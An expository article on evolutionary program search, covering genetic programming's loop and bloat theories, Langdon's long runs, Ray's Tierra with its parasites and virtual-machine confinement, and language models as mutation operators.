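# What genetic programming and artificial life research learned about open-ended search and control, and what still holds when language models write the programs

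## How programs are found by variation and selection

Evolutionary program search produces computer programs without anyone writing them by hand. A computer starts with a collection of programs, usually random and nearly all useless. It runs and scores each one, makes new programs by altering the higher-scoring ones, and repeats the process with the new programs. The person who sets up the search decides what counts as a good program but doesn't specify how it should work.

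Two fields gave the method its modern form around 1990. Genetic programming researchers used it to solve problems they had specified in advance. Artificial life researchers let programs copy themselves and compete, hoping to observe evolution outside biology. More recently, large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge collections of text and code to generate more, have begun to write the changes that used to be made at random.

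### The loop

The current set of programs is called the population. A fitness function, which people working with LLMs usually call an evaluator, runs each program and returns a score used to decide whether to keep it. Selection picks the parents of the next generation, and programs with better scores are more likely to be picked. Variation operators turn parents into children. Mutation replaces a random piece of one parent with new random code, and crossover inserts a piece of one parent into a copy of another. The process repeats until a program is good enough or time runs out, and the result is the best program found so far.

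Selection deliberately gives mediocre programs some chance to reproduce. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the most common scheme, the tournament, which draws a few programs at random and makes the best of them a parent. Only the ranking matters, so a single outstanding program cannot fill the next generation with its offspring, and a mediocre one can become a parent if it is drawn with weaker ones. A typical run takes at least 500 programs through ten to fifty generations. Crossover produces about 90% of the children and mutation about 1%.

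This grafting works only if any piece can fit anywhere. Genetic programming usually stores programs as trees, with operations at the forks and variables or constants at the tips, and practitioners choose operations that accept any other operation's output and never crash. Ordinary division can crash when the divisor is 0, so they substitute "protected division", which typically returns 1 in that case. They also choose a small set of operations to suit the problem, such as arithmetic for a formula or commands to move, turn and mop for a floor-cleaning robot.

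### One generation by hand

Poli and colleagues work through an example with a population of only four programs. The task is to recover the formula x² + x + 1 from its values at 21 points, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Fitting a formula to data like this is called symbolic regression. Programs are built from x, constants between −5 and 5, and the four operations of arithmetic, with protected division. A program's score is its total error, the sum of the gaps between its output and the right value at the 21 points, so lower is better.

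The four random starting programs are x + 1, x² + 1, the constant 2, and x. The first is off by x² at every point, and these errors add up to 7.7 over the 21 points. The second is off by x, and the absolute errors add up to 11.0. The constant 2 and x do worse, with total errors of 17.98 and 28.7. The best program in the first generation is therefore x + 1, a straight line, although the target is a curve.

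Now cross the two best. Crossover picks one node at random in each parent, here the ones in parentheses, and puts the branch from the second parent where the first parent's node used to be. The child is on the right:

```
 x² + 1               x + 1            x² + x + 1

    +                   -                   +
   / \                 / \                 / \
  1   *              (+)  0               1   *
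     / \             / \                     / \
   (x)  x           x   1                   +   x


/ \


x   1
```

The child computes 1 + (x + 1) × x, which multiplies out to x² + x + 1. Its error is 0, and the run is over. The whole second generation looks like this:

| Operation | Parent or parents (error) | Child | Child's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | x + 1 (7.7) | x + 1 | 7.7 |
| Mutation | 2 (17.98) | 1 | 11.0 |
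| Crossover | x + 1 (7.7) and x (28.7) | x | 28.7 |
| Crossover | x² + 1 (11.0) and x + 1 (7.7) | x² + x + 1 | 0 |

Poli and colleagues designed the example to finish in one generation, and the third row better shows what crossover often does. Even the successful crossover depended on where the cut happened to fall. If the cut had removed the multiplication instead of the x below it, the child would have been x + 2, with an error of 13.3, worse than either parent. The procedure has no way to distinguish the two cuts before scoring the children.

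### Landscapes and islands

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright drew evolution as movement over hilly ground. *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) reports that his mentor, E. M. East, had wanted pictures because he feared biologists would not follow the mathematics. The picture is still in use. For programs, a fitness landscape is the space of all possible programs, in which programs one variation apart are neighbours and height is fitness. A local optimum is a program that no neighbour beats, although a better program exists further away.

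The small regression problem has a local optimum. If the search uses only point mutation, which swaps a single node for another of the same kind, and starts from the tree for x + 1 drawn above, it can lower the error from 7.7 to 5.75 by changing the 1 to 1.25. After that no single swap helps, because x + 1.25 is the best straight line for these data and every swap that gives something other than a straight line of that slope does worse. But if crossover is allowed and the population contains x² + 1, the perfect answer is one step from x + 1. Which programs count as neighbours therefore depends on the variation operator.

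Wright thought the central problem of evolution was how species escape local optima. Selection moves a species up the nearest peak and keeps it there, because moving off the peak in any direction lowers fitness. Wright proposed that a species could escape if it were divided into small groups. Chance has more effect in a small group, so some groups drift downhill, and occasionally one reaches the foot of a higher peak, climbs it, and spreads its genes by migration. Biologists still disagreed about how often this happens in nature when Pigliucci wrote.

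An island model splits the population into groups that evolve apart and exchange members only occasionally, so that a good program on one island does not immediately displace everything on the others. The rate of exchange needs tuning. Poli and colleagues mention an early system, run on a grid of linked processors, for which experiments suggested that each group should trade 2% of its members with its four neighbours. One computer can keep the groups apart just as well as separate machines can.

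Pigliucci considers the landscape metaphor deeply flawed for biology. By Wright's own conservative figures, the landscape would need about 9,000 dimensions, and in a space like that there may be a path around a valley that blocks the way on a two-dimensional map. The metaphor is better defined for program search, because the variation operator determines exactly which programs are neighbors and the evaluator determines the height of each one. But a two-dimensional map can mislead in the same way there.

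### Three traditions

Genetic programming starts from a stated task. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that the search for an intelligent program could borrow from evolution, with changes to the program as the mutations and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, describe the attempts that followed, including Lawrence Fogel's work with simple state machines in the 1960s and the first program trees, by Cramer, in the 1980s. They credit John Koza with founding the modern field. Koza's book *Genetic programming* (1992) set out what is now the standard method. Its main novelties were probably subtree crossover and a large set of test problems. Koza kept mutation to a minimum to make clear that the method was more than random search. He wanted the method to be general, and a Stanford report he wrote in 1990 had already drawn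 its examples from differential equations, planning, neural network design and game playing.

Artificial life researchers set their programs no task. The field's first workshop, at Los Alamos in September 1987, brought together 160 computer scientists, biologists, physicists, anthropologists and others. In *Artificial Life*, Langton argued that because life on Earth is a single example, biologists cannot tell which features all living things must have and which are accidents of local history. Alien organisms were unlikely to turn up, so the only option was to make alternatives and study "life-as-it-could-be". Langton cared more about the continuing behaviour of such a system than about any final state. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Ray (1991) put the idea into practice with Tierra, a population of self-copying programs that competed for processor time and memory.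 Ray argued that simulations with a fitness function fixed in advance were "dead ended, not alive". *Creativity in Evolution* lists several precedents, the oldest being Barricelli's from 1957. Memory or processor time is scarce in such systems, so the programs that copy themselves best crowd out the rest, and selection happens without anyone scoring the programs.

Open-endedness research grew out of artificial life and studies how a process can keep producing novelty. Its model is the biosphere. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) points out that the same physical, chemical and biological mechanisms seem to have operated throughout the biosphere's history, and that most scientists see no end to what they produce. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces the phrase "open-ended evolution" to a 1991 paper by Lindgren. That same year, Ray defined life by two properties, self-replication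 and open-ended evolution. By 2000 Bedau and colleagues had listed the subject among the grand challenges of artificial life. Researchers still don't agree on a definition. Some require endless novelty, others require endless growth in complexity, and a few leave evolution out, so that any kind of system might qualify. In *Open-endedness* (2017), Stanley, Lehman and Soros presented the subject to a wider public as a grand challenge on a par with AI and a possible route to discovering intelligence.

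### Where a language model fits, and what control means

Older systems changed programs at random, and most random changes break a program. Ray observed that almost any mutation of ordinary machine code yields something that does not run, which is partly why he designed a special language of 32 instructions for Tierra. An LLM can replace the random operator while the population, evaluator and selection stay the same. The loop sends the LLM one or more of the better programs, asks for an improved version, and passes the result to the evaluator. Because the LLM has learned from code that people wrote, its changes are much more likely to make some sense and produce a program that runs, and the search can work in an ordinary programming language.

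People who write a program by hand know roughly what it is for, where it will run and how it works, but people who use a search to find one have to secure each of these separately. Control here means keeping the search aimed at what its designers wanted, and keeping the programs it produces confined and understandable. The aim depends mostly on the fitness function, which is often the only statement of the problem given to the search. Artificial life has no stated goal to miss, so control there is almost entirely a matter of confinement and understanding.

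Five problems have come up repeatedly. Programs grow from generation to generation without scoring any better, which researchers call bloat. Higher scores can lead away from the best solution. This property of the landscape is called deception, though it has nothing to do with lying. Some programs earn a high score without doing the intended task, because the evaluator measured something slightly different. Others do exactly what their designers asked, but nobody can work out how. Evolving code also needs limits on what it can run on, reach and affect. Ray made this point in 1991, warning that machine code evolving freely on real computers might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

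## Tree programs that grow without improving

A genetic programming run usually starts from small random trees, and in the early 1990s researchers noticed that the trees rarely stay small. Their average size typically stays level for some generations and then grows quickly. Poli and colleagues call this growth bloat only when it doesn't significantly improve fitness.

The condition about fitness matters because some growth is useful. In the regression example above, both parents of the perfect program had five nodes and the perfect program had seven, so a five-node limit would have excluded it. One of those parents, (x + 1) − 0, also contained a little inactive code, which is code that can be removed without changing what the program does. The subtraction and the 0 are inactive here. Bloat consists mostly of inactive code, in far larger amounts. It makes programs slow to run and hard to read,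 and bloated programs may also do worse on new data.

### Why the trees grow

Late in a run, almost no child beats the best program found so far. Most children match their parents or do worse, and selection removes the worse ones. Theories of bloat differ on why the survivors tend to be long.

McPhee and Miller's 1995 theory of replication accuracy holds that programs grow because inactive code protects active code from damage by crossover. Suppose two programs do the same job with the same ten active nodes, but one is 20 nodes long and the other 100. A cut at a random node hits active code half the time in the 20-node program and one time in ten in the 100-node program. The long program therefore has more children that work as well as it does. Those children tend to be long too, so the advantage repeats in every generation.

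Soule and Foster's removal bias theory attributes growth to the size of the branches that crossover removes. Everything below an inactive node is also inactive, so inactive code sits at the edges of a tree, in small branches. A child that loses one of these branches keeps its parent's fitness. A child that loses a large branch has probably lost active code with it, and selection removes that child. The replacement branch can come from anywhere in the other parent and is on average larger than the small inactive branch it replaces, so undamaged children are on average larger than their parents.

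A third explanation, the nature of program search spaces, is that long programs far outnumber short ones. With six inputs and four two-input logic operations, there are 6 possible programs of one node, 144 of three nodes, 6,912 of five and 414,720 of seven. Above a certain size, the share of programs that reach any given score hardly changes with length, so the number that reach it grows about as fast as the total. When a search can no longer improve its score and only finds programs that match it, most of those programs will therefore be long.

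The crossover bias theory, which Dignum, Poli and others proposed in 2007, attributes growth to selection acting on the spread of program sizes that crossover produces. When two three-node trees, each a root with two leaves, are crossed at randomly chosen nodes, there are nine equally likely pairs of cuts. Five give a child of three nodes, two give a child of one node, and two give a child of five. The average is still three. But a one-node program can rarely solve a problem, so selection discards it, and the average of the other seven children is about 3.6. Repeated crossover pushes a population towards a distribution with very many tiny programs and a long tail of large ones. Selection keeps removing the tiny ones, so the average size keeps rising.

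Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, tested whether programs need selection to grow. They evolved programs to steer a simulated ant along a trail of food, compared runs with and without selection on fitness, and concluded that selection causes the tendency to grow. This rules out the simplest explanation, that crossover alone makes programs longer. It doesn't show which of the four theories is right, because selection plays a part in all of them.

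Other evidence distinguishes these explanations better. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999), in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, tested the idea of protective code and found it incomplete. They thought the main cause was how fitness is distributed over the space of programs, and they built new variation operators that bloated considerably less. The protective account also doesn't predict how fast programs grow. Langdon pointed out in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* that people who reasoned from it had wrongly predicted exponential growth.

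*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) reports a later and much longer experiment that gave more support to protection. In a typical run, 6,695 children scored worse than their parents although both parents had the maximum score. About half of these children were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, 30% were larger, and the rest were the same size, as removal bias predicts. The effect of parent size was much bigger, with 90% of the parents that supplied the root smaller than the population average, as one would expect if larger trees are better protected from damage.

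The same runs gave mixed support to crossover bias. A formula for the program sizes that crossover would produce without selection predicted the peak and tails of the real distribution reasonably well, but not exactly. Poli and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the field still had no single accepted theory of why programs grow. The mechanisms are compatible, and several may operate in the same run.

### Average size as a matter of selection

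Poli and McPhee found an equation that any theory of bloat has to satisfy. When two trees swap branches, one gains what the other loses, so crossover on average leaves size where it was. The expected average size in the next generation then depends only on which programs selection picks as parents:

```
E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t)
```

Here μ(t+1) is the average program size in the next generation, ℓ is a program size, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection picks a program of that size in the current generation. The sum runs over all sizes. The equation holds for any selection method, provided crossover is symmetric, meaning that the probability of choosing particular cutting points does not depend on which parent comes first.

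Under fitness-proportional selection, a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. If a share Φ(ℓ, t) of the population has size ℓ, and these programs have average fitness f(ℓ), then p(ℓ, t) = Φ(ℓ, t) × f(ℓ) / f̄, where f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. Putting this into the equation and subtracting the current average size gives

```
expected change in average size = Cov(size, fitness) / f̄
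```

The covariance is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. Biologists call this relation the Robertson–Price identity, and it holds for any measurable trait. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, applied it to the body mass of young superb fairy-wrens. The identity also holds for tournament selection, where only rank counts, if one replaces fitness with the expected number of times a program becomes a parent.

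In a population of four programs with sizes of 1, 3, 5 and 7 nodes and fitnesses of 11, 14, 17 and 18, the average size is 4 and the average fitness is 15. The covariance between size and fitness is 6. Dividing it by the average fitness gives an expected increase of 6 / 15 = 0.4 nodes, so the expected average size in the next generation is 4.4. Weighting each size by its program's share of the total fitness gives the same answer, (1 × 11 + 3 × 14 + 5 × 17 + 7 × 18) / 60 = 4.4.

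Bloat therefore requires that longer programs become parents more often than their share of the population would predict. If short programs have more damaged children, or crossover keeps producing programs too small to work, the low scorers will be short and the covariance will be positive. The search-space theory fits the equation less easily. If bloat happened simply because there are more long programs to find, a population in which every program scored the same should keep growing under crossover, but the equation gives an expected growth of zero. Selection can also favor shorter programs. In Tierra, where shorter code takes less time to copy, programs shrank.

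Parsimony pressure, a penalty on size, works directly on the covariance. It replaces fitness f with f − c × ℓ, where c is the penalty per node. The covariance between size and the adjusted fitness is Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size), which is zero when

```
c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)
```

In the example the variance of size is 5, so c = 6 / 5 = 1.2.

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Fitness minus 1.2 per node | New chance of selection |
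|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 18.3% | 9.8 | 24.0% |
| 3 | 14 | 23.3% | 10.4 | 25.5% |
| 5 | 17 | 28.3% | 11.0 | 27.0% |
| 7 | 18 | 30.0% | 9.6 | 23.5% |

With the new chances, the expected average size is exactly 4, so expected growth is zero. But the penalty now gives the program with the highest fitness the lowest chance of becoming a parent. A run also has to keep the original scores, because the adjusted ones can no longer be used to tell whether a program has solved the problem.

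### Runs of up to a million generations

Most genetic programming runs stop within a hundred generations or limit the size of programs, so for years nobody had seen where unrestricted growth would lead. In 2000 Langdon predicted how fast programs would grow. Under ordinary crossover, trees seemed to deepen by a roughly constant number of levels per generation, and their shapes came to resemble random trees. A large random binary tree with N nodes has a depth of about √(2πN), so its size grows with the square of its depth. If depth increases steadily, size should therefore approach quadratic growth over time. At 2.4 levels per generation, a tree would have about 9,200 nodes after 100 generations and 36,700 after 200.

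Langdon tested this on two simple problems for up to 600 generations, with no size limit below a million nodes. In the first, a population of 50 programs had to recover the formula x⁴ − x² from ten points. The second was the six-input multiplexer, in which a population of 500 programs had to use two of the inputs to select which of the other four to output. These programs were scored on how many of the 64 possible input combinations they got right.

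If average program size grows as a power of the number of generations, the predicted limit for the exponent is 2. On the formula problem, the exponent rose from about 1 early on to 1.9 by generation 400, averaged over nine runs. The average leaves out a tenth run, which got stuck on a three-node program in generation 7. On the multiplexer problem, the exponent rose only from 1.25 to 1.5. Individual runs varied a good deal, but the difference between the two problems was too large to attribute to chance. The multiplexer trees were also large enough for the random-tree formula to apply, since most had passed 1,000 nodes by generation 90.

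Langdon's explanation was that selection had nearly stopped. In a large enough multiplexer tree, crossover almost always hits code that has no effect, and in some generations all 500 programs had the same score. Each tournament compared seven programs and picked the winner at random if all seven tied. The share of tournaments with such ties rose towards 100% in all ten runs. When programs differ less in fitness, selection adds less to their average size.

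In 2017 Langdon returned to the multiplexer problem and ran evolution for far more generations. In one run with 500 programs, the whole population first reached the maximum score in generation 312. After that, a third of the generations contained no program below the maximum, 28% contained one and 18% contained two. Breeding a generation took 1,000 tournaments, two for each child. When a generation had a single low scorer, it entered and lost about 14 of these, and the rest were ties with the winner chosen at random. The low scorers tended to be small, so this slight selection against them was enough to keep the average tree size rising slowly over thousands of generations, although the trees also shrank for long stretches.

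The trees had become very hard to damage. In one typical tree from generation 400, only 111 of the 15,495 nodes affected the output. In a tree from generation 500, 141 of 16,831 did. These nodes formed a core around the root that changed little over thousands of generations.

Other branches surrounded this core and gave the same output on every test. An AND with one input fixed at 0 always outputs 0, so the code that computes its other input has no effect. Deep nesting also produces constants, because each operation tends to lose information. An AND of two different inputs is true in only a quarter of cases, so its output carries less information than either input. After enough layers, a branch may output the same value on all 64 tests. In the 500 generations after the population first converged, 99.6% of children differed from their parents only in code below such a constant.

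From this Langdon worked out a rough limit to bloat. If crossover cuts a tree at random, the chance of hitting the core is about the core's size divided by the tree's size. Multiply by the number of programs and the result is the expected number of damaging cuts in a generation. It falls to one when

```
tree size ≈ population size × core size
```

With 500 programs and an average core of 497 nodes, the threshold is about 250,000 nodes. Above it, most generations contain no damaged program, so selection has nothing to act on and tree size drifts at random. It is unlikely to drift to zero, because small trees are easy to damage and selection would resume before then.

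To test the limit, Langdon reduced the population to 50 and ran it for up to 100,000 generations. For this population size, the estimated limit was about 25,000 nodes. The largest tree in each of the ten runs had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end of each run the average size had fallen to at most 6% of that maximum. The median of the average sizes was 42,507 nodes, which is close for such a rough estimate, though some trees grew far larger. Only two of the ten populations ever solved the problem.

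The multiplexer allows only 65 different scores, so ties are common. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) instead evolved programs to match the formula x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x², where the score is an average error and can improve by tiny amounts. All ten populations of 4,000 hit a limit of 15 million nodes within 10,000 generations. They also kept finding better programs, more than a thousand times in most runs, but the improvements became smaller and smaller. Fitness therefore improved as the programs grew, but very little for the millions of nodes added.

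Smaller populations allowed longer runs. In one population of 500, every program had the same score in 30% of generations. After its last improvement, the population averaged 0.38 low-scoring programs per generation, yet average program size still doubled in under 3,000 generations. Eleven populations of 48 went further, with four reaching a million generations and the other seven running out of memory. The largest tree had close to 400 million nodes. Growth had slowed, but only in a few unsuccessful runs with these tiny populations did tree size rise and fall without a trend, as it had in the multiplexer runs. Langdon and Banzhaf left open whether bloat always ends on continuous problems, even with unlimited memory.

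### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to limit program size or depth. Koza's version returned a copy of a parent whenever a child was too large. Poli and colleagues point out that parents near the limit have oversized children more often, so the system copies them more often and the population fills with programs just under the limit. Giving an oversized child a fitness of zero, or trying the crossover again, avoids this. Depth limits produce bushy trees, and size limits produce stringy ones. As a rule of thumb, Poli and colleagues suggest setting the limit by estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and adding 50% to 200%.

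Limits take effect early in a run. Langdon calculated that a population with an average starting depth of 3.64, deepening by 1.2 levels a generation, would reach the customary limit of 17 levels by about generation 12. In a test run, populations with and without the limit began to diverge at that point. Once a whole population is close to a limit, crossover can make few changes that stay within it, and the search may converge prematurely on a poor program. But a depth limit might help with parity problems, where the program must determine whether the number of true inputs is even, because bushy trees are more likely than random ones to solve them.

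Parsimony pressure sets no hard limit on size, but it works only if the penalty is well chosen. Programs still bloat if the penalty is too small, and if it is too large, the search mostly minimises size and settles on tiny, useless programs. In the four-program example, a penalty of 0.5 per node still gives growth of about 0.27 nodes per generation, and a penalty of 2 makes the one-node program the best of the four. The right penalty may differ between problems, and between generation 10 and generation 100 of the same run.

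Poli and McPhee recalculated c = Cov / Var in every generation. In 500-generation runs on the six-input multiplexer, this prevented runaway growth, although average size drifted a little. With a variant of the method, they could make average size follow a chosen curve, even a sine wave, but someone still has to decide what size the programs should be.

Poli's Tarpeian method is cruder. It picks some of the longer-than-average programs at random and gives them a fitness of zero without running them. This saves the time of running them, but it may discard a good program.

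Size can also be a second objective. One program dominates another if it is fitter and no larger, or smaller and at least as fit, and selection favours programs that no other program dominates. Nobody then has to decide how much fitness should offset an extra node. But in the four-program example every larger program is also fitter, so none dominates another, and selection favours the one-node program, which has the lowest fitness, as much as the fittest.

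A milder rule uses size only to break ties. In *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) proved how much this rule can save in a very simple search. The search keeps a single tree, changes it only by mutation, which adds, deletes or relabels a leaf, and accepts the new tree if it scores no worse. On a test problem called MAJORITY, each leaf is a vote for or against one of n variables. A variable counts towards the score if it has at least one vote for it and no more votes against it than for it.

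If the starting tree has T leaves and ties go to the smaller tree, the expected number of steps to a perfect score grows in proportion to T + n log n. Without size control, it grows no faster than T log T + n (log n)³. Bloat therefore slows the search by at most logarithmic factors here. The proof covers a toy problem in which every leaf is only a vote, so it may have little bearing on programs whose parts interact.

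Tie-breaking would have no effect on the four programs in the example, since no two of them tie. It suits the late multiplexer populations much better, because nearly all programs in them tied.

Other remedies change the variation operator. Size-fair crossover limits the size of the new branch based on the size of the one it replaces. Hoist mutation replaces a branch with a smaller piece of itself, so the child is always smaller than its parent.

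### Causes that remain without crossover

Crossover bias depends entirely on swapping branches, because swapping produces the surplus of tiny programs. Removal bias requires an operator that replaces small inactive branches at the edges of a tree with pieces of unrelated size. An operator that matches the size of the inserted piece to that of the removed branch should eliminate most of this bias.

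Replication accuracy is a more general explanation, because padding protects a program whenever a change lands at a random place and is likely to do harm, whether the change comes from crossover or mutation. The protection disappears if the number of changes rises with the length of the program. Langdon notes that when every node has a fixed chance of mutation, the risk to the active code depends only on how much active code there is. In 2002, Banzhaf and Langdon built a model without trees, in which each program had only a fitness, an amount of active code and an amount of inactive code. Mutation in the model did not favour longer or shorter programs, but the model still showed effects very similar to those in real runs.

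The search-space theory is the broadest. Langdon and colleagues argue that bloat is generally inherent in any search over variable-length programs unless something biases the search towards shorter ones. Experiments on the ant problem with mutation alone support part of this. Hill climbing, which keeps one program and accepts changes that do not lower its score, bloated when mutation drew new branches without regard to length, but not when the new branches matched the length of the old ones on average. Populations, however, bloated under both kinds of mutation, perhaps because their programs compete and those with more padding have more undamaged children.

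When a language model rewrites a whole program, the lengths it tends to write also affect whether its programs grow, because it neither swaps random branches nor samples evenly from all possible programs.

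## Tierra: self-copying programs and how they were confined

Extra code carried almost no penalty for the tree programs of the previous section, but in Tierra it took up time. The self-copying programs there shrank, in one run to about a quarter of their original length. Ray also had to decide where such programs could safely run.

According to Steven Levy's *Artificial Life* (1992), Ray first planned to release the programs into the memory of an isolated personal computer labelled "containment facility", with metal bars across its disk drive and serial port. The Internet worm, a self-copying program, had spread across the network in November 1988, and one that also evolved might be much harder to remove. In October 1989 Ray took the idea to Los Alamos, where Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested a simulated computer instead. Any computer can imitate any other, so Ray could write his programs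 in the machine code of a computer that nobody had built, and they would not work outside the simulation.

### A computer that exists only in software

Ray treated memory as space and processor time as energy. Tierra's memory, which he called the soup, has room for 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor, with a few registers that each hold one number and an instruction pointer that marks the next instruction to run. The simulated processors take short turns on the real one. A program can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block that it reserves for a child, but it can read and run any other program's code.

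When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts killing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program moves up when it runs an instruction that causes an error, and down when it successfully runs either of two difficult instructions, so faulty programs tend to die early. Older programs are also more likely to die. The reaper frees a dead program's memory but leaves its code in place.

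Tierra flips random bits in the soup, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed. It also makes copying errors, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. The processors are slightly unreliable, so an instruction that should add 1 occasionally adds 2 or nothing.

In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) recalled that Langton, Farmer, Walter Fontana and Stephanie Forrest all warned him that random changes to ordinary machine code would produce only junk. In response, he designed a language more tolerant of such changes. If an instruction makes no sense, the processor records an error and goes on to the next one.

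Tierra's instructions also contain no numbers. Core Wars, a game in which programs compete for memory, has only about ten basic operations, but each comes with numerical addresses, which by Ray's count makes roughly 10¹¹ different instructions. Tierra has 32, one for each five-bit pattern, so flipping a bit always gives another valid instruction.

Tierra uses patterns to specify where a jump should land, whereas ordinary machine code uses numbers. Two of its 32 instructions do nothing and serve only as the marks 0 and 1 in these patterns. A jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest place in memory that has the complementary pattern, 1110. Ray borrowed this idea from molecules, which bind to each other by matching shapes rather than by using addresses.

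### One program and its descendants

Ray wrote a single program by hand, the ancestor. It has 80 instructions, of which 48 are the do-nothing marks that label its parts:

```
1111   find own start and end, subtract to get own size
1101   reserve space for a child, call copy procedure, divide, repeat
1100   copy procedure: copy one instruction at a time until finished
1110   end of program
```

The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one, because it measures itself only once. Ray wrote it to test the simulator and expected to spend years designing better self-copying programs. He first let it run freely on the night of 3 January 1990. In a typical run, the soup fills with about 375 copies after 400,000 executed instructions, and from then on the programs compete for space.

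Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. A single flipped bit can lead to one by changing the label of the copy procedure, 1100, into 1110, the label for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures its own length as 45 instead of 80, so its child lacks the copy procedure. The child, a parasite, cannot reproduce alone. But its search for a copy procedure continues into neighbouring memory, and if an intact program lies within a few hundred instructions, the parasite's processor runs that program's copying code. The host loses nothing directly. In *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger, Ray compared the parasite to someone reading a newspaper over another person's shoulder.

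Parasites copy themselves faster than their hosts because they are shorter, but they die out where hosts are scarce. When Ray put the 45-instruction parasite in a soup with the ancestor, their numbers rose and fell in a stable cycle. In a soup with one 79-instruction program that was immune to it, the parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared. Levy describes one way in which hosts became immune, which was to stop keeping their size and location in the registers. A parasite that ran their code lost the record of its own size and location and could not copy itself again. These hosts had to measure themselves after every copy, which took time, but they gained more from being free of parasites. A 51-instruction parasite later got around the immunity of the 79-instruction program, but none of the 14 other parasites of that length that Ray tested could.

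Other hosts, called hyper-parasites, used the parasites to reproduce. When a parasite calls a hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the procedure jumps into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. The loop resets the registers to the hyper-parasite's size and location, so the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. The parasites died out, leaving a population of closely related programs.

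Among these relatives, 61-instruction programs appeared that could reproduce only when next to each other in memory. To measure itself, such a program jumps to a label at its end instead of its beginning. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands at the end of that neighbour, and execution continues into the program's own beginning. Then 27-instruction cheaters appeared between the neighbours and took control of the processor as execution passed from one to the next. The sequence took about a billion instructions, or three and a half days at the speed of Ray's laptop.

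Ray had written none of this into the ancestor. It was possible because the memory rules stopped programs from overwriting each other's code but not from running it. Parasites also helped keep the population varied. In one experiment without mutation, Ray started with 20 programs of different lengths, and only the eight smallest lengths survived. When he added one parasite, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's own.

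Ray also tried to stop evolution by turning mutation off, but it continued. Some parasites copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it between programs, which was enough to produce new variants.

### The price of size

Programs shrank because of the way Tierra shared out processor time. Suppose a program has n instructions and executes k instructions for each one it copies. One copy then takes k × n steps. Ray made the length of a turn proportional to n raised to a power p, which he could choose, so

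```
turns needed for one copy  ∝  k × n / nᵖ  =  k × n¹⁻ᵖ
```

When p is 0, every program gets turns of equal length, and a program of 80 instructions needs twice as many turns to copy itself as an equally efficient one of 40. Longer programs therefore have fewer children, so the covariance between size and reproduction is negative, and average size falls. When p is 1, size cancels out and only k matters. When p is above 1, longer programs have the advantage.

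Ray tried all three settings. When p was 1, program lengths stayed in the 80s for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million. When he favoured long programs, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000. The programs therefore shrank because of a setting Ray had chosen, not because self-copying code generally tends to shrink.

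Longer programs were also more likely to be copied with errors, even when turns were proportional to size. At Ray's usual copying error rates, an 80-instruction program has a 3% to 8% chance of an error in each copy, while a 1,000-instruction program averages between 0.4 and 1 errors per copy. Two populations died out soon after their most common program length rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400. Ray suspected that programs of that length could hardly copy themselves accurately.

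The smallest self-sufficient program, at 22 instructions, came from a separate set of runs that favoured small size. Other runs in the set got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, apparently at local optima. Ray's *Evolutionary Optimization* (1995) reports that programs improved fastest when one in four mutated per generation, and that whole populations sometimes died at higher rates.

The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 steps, 5.75 times faster than the ancestor, which took 839. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of 3.6. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from using fewer steps to copy each instruction, 6.6 instead of 10.5.

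A program can also become faster by growing longer. The ancestor's copying loop checks whether it has finished after copying each instruction. *An Intricate Adaptation* (Ray, 1995) describes a run of fifteen billion instructions in which one program evolved a loop that copied three instructions between checks. Human programmers also use this technique, which they call loop unrolling. The longer loop took six steps per instruction copied, compared with ten for the ancestor's loop.

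### Ray's case for confinement

Ray thought evolving programs could be dangerous and wanted them kept confined at least until people understood what they could do. His main safeguard was that Tierra's programs run only on a simulated processor, so on a real computer they are data, like the text in a word processor file.

Ray had another reason to think the danger was small. Real machine code was probably too brittle to evolve, and he wrote in 1991 that this might make the other worries moot. If he was right, an escaped program would be harmless even if someone translated it into real machine code, because it could not adapt.

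Whether Tierra's programs can reach the real machine depends on how Ray wrote the simulator, which a programmer can check by reading the code. The brittleness argument, however, is an empirical guess about every ordinary computer, and Ray's *Living Together* (1995) says that it "remains untested".

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) partly supports the argument from design. It points out that in systems like Tierra, much of the copying machinery belongs to the virtual machine, which reserves memory, decodes instructions and starts the child program. If Tierra's programs were moved to another computer, they would lack these services, which they need to reproduce, and a processor that could read their instructions.

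### How brittle real code turned out to be

Forrest, one of the 1989 sceptics, later helped measure how often a random change breaks ordinary software. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly copied, deleted or swapped statements or machine-level instructions in 22 existing programs. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all their tests.

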